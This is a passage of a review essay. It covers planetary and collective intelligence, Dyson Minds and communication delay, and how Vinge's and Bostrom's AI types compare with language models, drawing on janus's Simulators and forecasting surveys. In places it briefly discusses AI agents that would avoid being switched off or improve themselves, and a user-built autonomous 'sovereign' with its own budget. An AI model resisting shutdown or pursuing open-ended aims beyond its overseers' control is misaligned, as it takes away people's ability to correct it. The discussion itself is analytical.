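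Lineweaver (2022), in *Planetary Intelligence*, objects that nobody can rank biospheres by intelligence, since it makes little sense to ask whether a jungle is smarter than a desert, or a planet with oxygen smarter than one without. Lineweaver also finds the mature technosphere very speculative, because technological civilisation is only a few hundred years old, and calls the proposal a useful fiction that may encourage people to look after the Earth. Frank and colleagues would accept part of this, since the University of Rochester reports that they describe their paper as a "thought experiment". The first three stages draw on evidence from the Earth's history, though whether to call that history intelligent is a matter of definition. The fourth stage is conceivable but has no known examples.

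### One agent or many

Some writers predict a single planetary agent. The computer scientist Valentin Turchin expected people to merge into a "superbeing" through direct connections between their nervous systems. Sara Walker, who co-wrote the planetary intelligence paper, writes in OpenMind that individuals like us may be a passing phase on the way to a collective intelligence that acts intentionally on a global scale.

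One way to test whether a group is an agent is to disturb it and see whether it finds a new way to reach its supposed goal, even when none of its members cares about that goal. This is a better test than looking for orderly behaviour, which many agents pursuing separate goals can also produce. If a shop's supplier goes bankrupt, the shop would find another even if every employee privately wanted to work elsewhere, so the shop's goal explains behaviour that the employees' personal goals do not.

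Markets do poorly on this test. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) describes the market as a distributed control system, and the market does respond to disturbances, as the flooded lithium mine shows. But the buyers' and sellers' own goals fully explain the response. If everyone lost interest in electric cars, the market would stop supplying lithium for them.

Wikipedia does somewhat better. When someone vandalises an article, another editor usually repairs it, and written rules keep the work consistent as editors come and go. However, many of the editors want an accurate encyclopaedia, so the repairs are little evidence of a goal separate from theirs. Heylighen judged in 2011 that Wikipedia approached a world memory but was still far from an autonomous global brain.

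States are the best candidates for group agents. They have budgets, laws and procedures for settling disagreements, and they can keep to a treaty long after the people who signed it have left office. But no state is planetary in scale, since there are about 200 of them, and they often work against each other. It is unclear whether the systems that do span the planet are agents.

States could form a single agent only if they had a way to settle on common goals, and voting may not be enough. Suppose three equal blocs of countries rank three climate policies:

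| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cut emissions | Adapt to warming | Cool the planet artificially |
| B | Adapt to warming | Cool the planet artificially | Cut emissions |
| C | Cool the planet artificially | Cut emissions | Adapt to warming |

The world as a whole may have no first choice even when each bloc within it does. This happens if, out of three blocs, two prefer cutting emissions to adapting, two prefer adapting to artificial cooling, and two prefer artificial cooling to cutting emissions. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can satisfy a few reasonable conditions and always avoid such problems. Frank and colleagues cite the theorem as a sign that a collective's preferences may not match its members'. The theorem doesn't make a planetary agent impossible, since states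 face the same problem and still reach decisions, but more communication alone won't solve the problem.

A world dictator could solve this problem by choosing for everyone. The planet might then act as a single agent, but Frank and colleagues would probably not call it a planetary intelligence, because the control would be local. A mature technosphere needs no central authority, so evidence for planetary intelligence in their sense would not confirm the forecast of a single agent.

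The best support for the forecast is an analogy with evolution, in which single cells joined to form bodies and some insects came to live in colonies. The analogy shows that separate living things can become parts of a larger one, but not that people will. Heylighen notes that such transitions are rare and difficult because free riders can exploit those who cooperate. In 2011 he concluded that humanity was not yet a superorganism.

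### How far apart the parts of a mind can be

Distance also limits how unified a mind can be, because no signal travels faster than light. In June 2025 about 25 researchers met at MIT to discuss the extreme case, "Dyson Minds", which are hypothetical artificial intelligences that run on swarms of machines in space and draw energy from a star or a black hole. The workshop's report, *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes *coherent* minds, which act as one, from *incoherent* ones, which are more like ecosystems of cooperating and competing minds. It separately distinguishes *engineered* minds from *emergent* ones. Either kind could act as a unit or break up into rivals.

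The table shows the delay between the most distant parts of four systems. The brain figure assumes signals travel at 10 metres a second, though speeds in real nerve fibres vary widely.

| System | Greatest distance | One-way delay | Time for a question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 15 cm | 15 milliseconds | 30 milliseconds |
| Network around the Earth | 20,000 km | 67 milliseconds | 0.13 seconds |
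| Swarm as wide as the Earth's orbit | 300 million km | 17 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Swarm one parsec in radius around a black hole | 6.5 light years | 6.5 years | 13 years |

Light travels about a third slower in optical cables than in empty space, so a signal takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth, which is less than a person's reaction time. The speed of light therefore doesn't prevent a planet-wide mind from thinking at roughly human speed. The ozone treaty took two years because governments had to agree, and faster communication would hardly have shortened that time.

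Communication delays matter more for a faster mind. An ordinary processor completes about 200 million steps in 67 milliseconds, so the parts of a planetary computer would do a great deal of computation between messages. In a swarm as wide as the Earth's orbit, a mind that thought 1,000 times faster than a person would experience the 33-minute wait for an answer as 23 days.

Curtis and colleagues suggest that whether a Dyson Mind is one intelligence or a federation may depend more on communication delay than on available energy. They expect a large mind to think at several speeds, with fast local parts that work independently and a slow global layer that combines their results and sets their goals. If so, a coherent mind may have no maximum size. A seventeenth-century trading company could act as one organisation even though its letters to Asia took months, but it could not coordinate a response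 to a sudden attack, and its distant offices had time to develop their own plans. A mind spread over light years would have the same weaknesses, and Curtis and colleagues say that building a coherent one would require keeping the same purpose for tens of thousands of years.

The parts are also limited in how much information they can exchange. By one estimate, a good radio link would need about a day to send 10 terabytes. In the one-parsec swarm, transmitting more than about a zettabyte (a billion terabytes) would take longer than loading the data onto a machine and waiting 30,000 years for it to complete an orbit. The parts could share their conclusions fairly quickly, but not all the information behind them.

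Nobody has observed a Dyson Mind. Lineweaver treats the lack of any sign of alien technology as perhaps the strongest evidence against long-lasting technospheres, but adds that the strength of this evidence depends on what we expect to find. A bucket of seawater with no fish in it doesn't show that the sea has no fish, but a bucket with no viruses would be good evidence that the sea has no viruses. If civilisations spread everywhere once they can travel between stars, we should have seen one by now, but if they stay in their home systems, we may not have looked hard enough.

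A Dyson Mind would also be easy to mistake for something natural. It would have to give off waste heat as infrared light, and Curtis and colleagues calculate that a swarm capturing a tenth of the light around a bright black hole could glow about as strongly as the dust usually found there. They recommend searching existing telescope data for unusual sources. Known physics limits what such a mind could be like, but so far the only evidence that one exists or ever will is that we can conceive of it.

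## How well the predicted types have matched what was built

Vernor Vinge's 1993 list of possible forms of superhuman intelligence and Nick Bostrom's 2014 list are now old enough to check against events. Neither has an entry for the general-purpose language model. Vinge's entries are so broad that such a model arguably falls under several of them, while Bostrom's are too narrow to include it.

### Vinge's four routes

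Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that technology would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described four routes:

1. People build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network "wakes up", together with its users, as a superhuman mind.
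3. People become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates mainly on its steady progress. He said that if he was wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex machines. Performance did not level off. At the 1.5-fold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues report, a dollar buys roughly 650,000 times as much computing power in 2026 as it did in 1993.

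Vinge was less successful at ranking the routes. He thought amplifying human intelligence would very likely be much easier than building AI from scratch, because the human brain had already solved the hardest problems. Of the projects he suggested, he thought the internet was advancing fastest and might lead to superhuman intelligence first.

The first route has progressed furthest. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI achievements, including a proof that solutions to a version of the equations of fluid flow can become infinite in a finite time, and the translation of 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks. These systems are still not superhuman at everything, and nobody knows whether any of them is "awake".

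The second and third routes have produced useful technology but no superhuman minds. Vinge wanted people to use computers and networks without sitting at a desk, and phones now let billions of people do so. He also suggested that teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Such teams did compete, but chess programs became so strong that a human partner now adds little. The web and its users can do things that no individual can, but they show no sign of being a single agent. As for the fourth route, no drug or genetic change has yet given anyone a superhuman intellect.

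The routes also overlap. If a mathematician finds a proof with the help of a language model trained on data from the internet, that could count as progress on the first three. This makes Vinge's list hard to refute, since almost any advance in computing supports some part of it.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* divides advanced AI by what people ask of it and how much freedom they give it:

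- An *oracle* answers questions.
- A *genie* carries out a command and then waits for the next one.
- A *sovereign* pursues broad, long-term aims in the world without waiting for commands.
- A *tool* performs a particular task and has no aims beyond it.

Bostrom wanted to compare the safety of these designs, and did not predict which would come first. His list is therefore a forecast only in a weak sense, in that it would be a poor guide if the most advanced systems turned out to be something else. By late 2026, each type has at least a partial match:

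| Type | Closest match | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A chatbot that answers a factual question | It will also write fiction or argue for a false claim on request |
| Genie | An AI agent that works on a software task for a day and then stops | The same model can work as a chatbot |
| Sovereign | The OpenLife agents, which had budgets of their own | None earned enough to keep itself running |
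| Tool | A route planner | It is far too narrow to be a superintelligence |

Even systems with one narrow job can be hard to classify. *Simulators*, a 2022 AI Alignment Forum essay by the pseudonymous author janus, gives the Go program AlphaGo as an example of an agent. But AlphaGo also meets the essay's definition of a tool, because it performs one task, only when someone starts a game, and has no other objective.

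A larger problem is that the chatbot, the software agent and the OpenLife agents all run on language models. If the same model can be an oracle, a genie or a small-scale sovereign, Bostrom's list does not give a type for the model itself.

### The type that nobody listed

Predicting text was an old idea when Bostrom wrote. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described how to generate text by estimating which letter is likely to come next. Yet even people who worked on the method did not foresee where it could lead. "Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling", a 2016 Google Brain paper, justified better text prediction by its benefits for speech recognition and translation, according to *Simulators*. Janus had also trained small text predictors in the mid-2010s without asking what would happen if they kept improving. The earliest discussion of that question janus knew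 of was a short post from 2019.

Theorists had understandable reasons to focus on types of AI other than those that were built. During the 2010s, the most promising path to AGI seemed to be reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for good results. This method tends to produce agents that pursue goals, so theorists naturally assumed that a very capable system would have a goal, and they classified future systems by how people might control it.

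*Simulators* argues that models trained only to predict text do not fit any of the older types. Such a model can plan a smuggler's journey in response to one prompt and the border guards' search in response to another, so neither character's goal is the model's own. The paper also argues against treating the model as an agent whose goal is accurate prediction. Such an agent should try to make its text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid being switched off. Training doesn't reward any of this, because the model only predicts existing text, and nobody acts on the text it generates and scores the consequences.

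Nor is the model an oracle, because its training rewards it for matching what people write, whether or not it is true. Suppose that 70% of the texts that name the capital of Australia say Canberra and 30% say Sydney. If the model gives Canberra a probability of *q*, its average penalty under the usual training rule is

−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

The penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when *q* is 0.7. For a model that was 99% sure of the right answer, it would be 1.39. Training therefore pushes the model to reproduce the common mistake about as often as people make it. People can still get better answers by changing the prompt. The essay quotes a user who got the correct answer after telling the model to simulate a "supersmart" version of itself.

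In the essay, Janus rejects "tool" because developers did not build the model for any particular task, and "genie" because following instructions is only one of many patterns in human text. Janus proposes calling the model a *simulator* and the characters and events it generates *simulacra*. A simulator relates to its simulacra as the laws of physics relate to the things they govern. The same laws govern a rock and a chess player who wants to win, and one simulator can likewise generate simulacra with or without goals.

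This describes a model trained only on prediction well, but the name can mislead in two ways. It refers to what happens when people use the model to produce text one step at a time, which does not show that the network contains a working copy of the world. It also does not mean the model is limited to human ability, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A person can write "3,127 = 53 × 59" by multiplying two primes, but a model predicting what comes after "3,127 =" has to find the factors. *Simulators* itself says a system that could predict everything would be more formidable than any of the people it predicts.

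### How later training changed the models

The essay appeared about three months before ChatGPT, and developers have since changed how they train language models. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, the computing power used in the later stages of training has begun to match and overtake that used in the initial training on text. These later stages often use reinforcement learning on artificial tasks. For example, a model may write a program and receive a reward if the program passes a set of tests.

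This removes a premise of the essay's argument, which was that a text predictor has no reason to choose output for its consequences because nobody scores those consequences during training. Reinforcement learning does score them, so models trained this way are more like agents, although a reward for finishing a programming task does not necessarily give a model long-term aims.

The idea of a simulator may still be partly right if, as the persona selection model holds, later training mainly refines one of the simulated characters. But that character need not keep closely imitating a person. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that models resemble people less after this later training.

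Bostrom's types have thus returned, but they now describe the jobs systems do more than kinds of system. Rewarding a model for correct answers makes it more like an oracle, while rewarding it for completed tasks makes it more like a genie. *Simulators* had already classed InstructGPT and Codex, early models trained to follow instructions and write code, as genies. A user can also change a model's type without any training, for example by writing a short program that repeatedly prompts a question-answering model for the next step, carries out that step and returns the result. If the user also gives this system a bank account and an open-ended aim, it begins to resemble a sovereign. Preventing sovereigns would therefore require controlling how people use models, as well as which models developers release.

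### Whole brain emulation

The lists of predicted types did not include language models before they were built. Whole brain emulation has been clearly described for decades, but nobody has yet emulated a human brain. It means running a program that mimics the internal workings of a particular brain closely enough to reproduce what matters about it. The approach is attractive because it would not require a theory of intelligence. If researchers copied the right details accurately, the copy should think like the original.

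Finding and recording those details is the hard part. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram is also not enough to simulate a brain, because it leaves out much of how each neuron responds to signals and how the connections change with experience.

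Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* in early 2025 mostly placed brain emulation in the distant future. They cited limits in scanning and computing, and one noted that past projects, including part of the European Union's Human Brain Project of 2013–2023, had not achieved their ambitious goals. Others expected funding to go to AI projects more likely to make money. Some thought AI could speed up the work, in which case superintelligence might come first and help create brain emulation.

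### Why the probabilities can add up to more than 100%

The probabilities of overlapping types need not add up to 100%. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance that the first superintelligence will be a group of AIs, and a 60% chance that AIs will have done most of the research that led to it. These add up to 130%, but they are consistent because both descriptions could fit the same system. Scaling them down to 54% and 46% to make them add up to 100% would misreport what the forecaster believes.

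The forecaster can fix this by dividing the possibilities into combinations that exclude one another:

| | AIs did most of the research | People did most of the research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of AIs | 45% | 25% | 70% |
| Single AI | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The four combinations add up to 100%, and the chance that at least one of the original descriptions fits is 85%. The forecaster has to judge separately the 45% chance that both fit, because the original two numbers only limit it to between 30% and 60%.

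Four yes-or-no properties would give 16 combinations, which is a lot to estimate. It is often easier to ask about each property separately, without adding up the answers. Another option is to ask which type will come first, but this works only if the types have clear boundaries. Otherwise, a single system could be the first example of two types.

### Four pathways from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways by which AI might go from AGI to superintelligence, and say that all four could happen at the same time. The pathways therefore need the same care as other overlapping types.

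| Pathway | What would happen | What makes it hard to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more computing power, larger models and more data | Nobody knows how far greater scale will translate into new abilities |
| New paradigms | Researchers find very different designs or training methods | Breakthroughs are hard to predict, and may bring new obstacles |
| Groups of agents | Many AGIs work together and achieve more than any one of them | How group abilities emerge is poorly understood |
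| Recursive improvement | AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI | There is no precedent to learn from |

They say that scaling is the only pathway that "at least allows for fitting forecasting models on historic data". Researchers have records of how models improved as developers added computing power, data and parameters, and can extrapolate from them. Even these forecasts may fail if the trend breaks, for instance because developers run out of good training text.

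The missing data can make a large difference to predictions about recursive improvement. Suppose AI's ability, on some suitable scale, doubles in a year. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. If each takes 50% longer, the tenth alone takes 38 years. The first year looks the same in both cases, and there are no earlier examples to show which is more likely. In practice, shortages of energy, chips or good tests of ability would stop the accelerating growth long before it became infinite.

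The boundaries between pathways are also unclear. Genewein and colleagues divide recursive improvement into three kinds. In *genetic* improvement, AI designs better code and chips for its successors. In *memetic* improvement, it produces useful data, such as proofs and software tools, that later systems can build on. In *cooperative* improvement, agents specialise, which frees resources for more agents and further specialisation. Cooperative improvement is close to the pathway through groups, but a group could become superintelligent with fixed resources, whereas cooperative improvement requires it to keep reinvesting the resources it frees.

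This list starts from AGI, so unlike Vinge's it includes no route through biology or through people linked closely to computers. The other three pathways are harder to predict than scaling because data on them is lacking, but that does not make them less likely.

### What the digital minds survey measured

*Futures with Digital Minds* reports a survey that Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad ran in February and March 2025. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system with subjective experience. The 67 participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four reported no specific expertise.

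One question asked how likely it was that some systems of each kind could, in principle, have subjective experience. Another asked which kind would be the first digital mind. The median answers were:

| Kind of system | Could have experiences in principle | Will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Machine learning system, such as a language model | 70% | 50% |
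| Other, such as a quantum computer | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind will ever exist | not asked | 20% |

The first column adds up to far more than 100% because all three kinds could be possible. In the second column, each participant's answers had to total 100%, but the medians total 95% because each was taken separately. Some participants were unsure whether the kinds overlapped, since a machine learning system might also simulate a brain.

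The 88% mostly reflects a philosophical opinion that many participants expressed, that experience depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. It is not a forecast that anyone will build a conscious brain simulation, since brain simulations come first in one column but a distant second among the three kinds in the other. Events could not test the figure either. A conscious brain simulation could be possible in principle even if nobody ever built one, and if someone built a simulation that behaved exactly like a person, people could still disagree about whether it had experiences.

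The answers also depend on who took part. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through research groups that study digital minds, and warn that their sample probably has too many people who consider the subject important. The researchers on digital minds gave a median 50.5% chance that digital minds would exist by 2040, while the professional forecasters gave 15%. Seven forecasters are too few to show what forecasters in general believe, but a gap that large is a reason not to rely on the overall median. Avin recommends treating expert surveys as evidence of what people currently believe, because all the estimates could be wrong in the same way.

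Forecasts are easier to check if they define a type by things people can observe. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) leaves open whether digital minds are conscious and defines them by five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and grow, and general intelligence. A system scores from 1 to 3 on each trait, and a total of *n* gives it a "mindedness" of *n*<sup>2</sup>/225. A system with a total of 10 has a mindedness of 44%, about twice the 22% of a system with a total of 7.

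The scale is somewhat arbitrary, since even a system with the lowest score on every trait gets 11%. But people could use it in 2035 to check a forecast made today, which they could not do with a definition based on consciousness. Shiller estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty range of several orders of magnitude. The count also depends on the choice of unit, since one model that acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred minds.

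### Whether lists help people prepare

Avin accepts that no method reliably predicts the future of AI, but argues that thinking about possible futures can make surprises rarer and give people a common language for discussing which futures they want.

Language models are a difficult case for the first of these benefits, because they surprised many of the people who had thought hardest about future AI. The older types may have made the surprise worse. *Simulators* argues that researchers underestimated GPT-3 because they tested it like an oracle, with lists of questions that each had one right answer. These tests gave little idea of what it could do when it worked through a problem in many steps. The essay also quotes the AI researcher Alex Flint, who warned that if people assume every powerful AI must be an agent, they may build only agents and so make the assumption true.

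The claim about a common language is more convincing. Janus could explain what was new about language models by comparing them with agents, oracles and tools, which readers already understood. When developers later turned the models into agents, people could draw on years of work about how agents might behave, including why they might resist being switched off. That work was useful even though it had not predicted which systems would become agents.

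Researchers could test whether lists of possible AI types reduce surprise by giving one to half of a group of officials, then asking the whole group to respond to a fictional system that is not on the list. If the officials who had seen the list noticed the important differences sooner than the others, that would support Avin's defence. If they tried to force the system into a familiar type, the list would have made them less prepared. Role-play exercises, which Avin thinks deserve more attention, would be a practical way to run this test.
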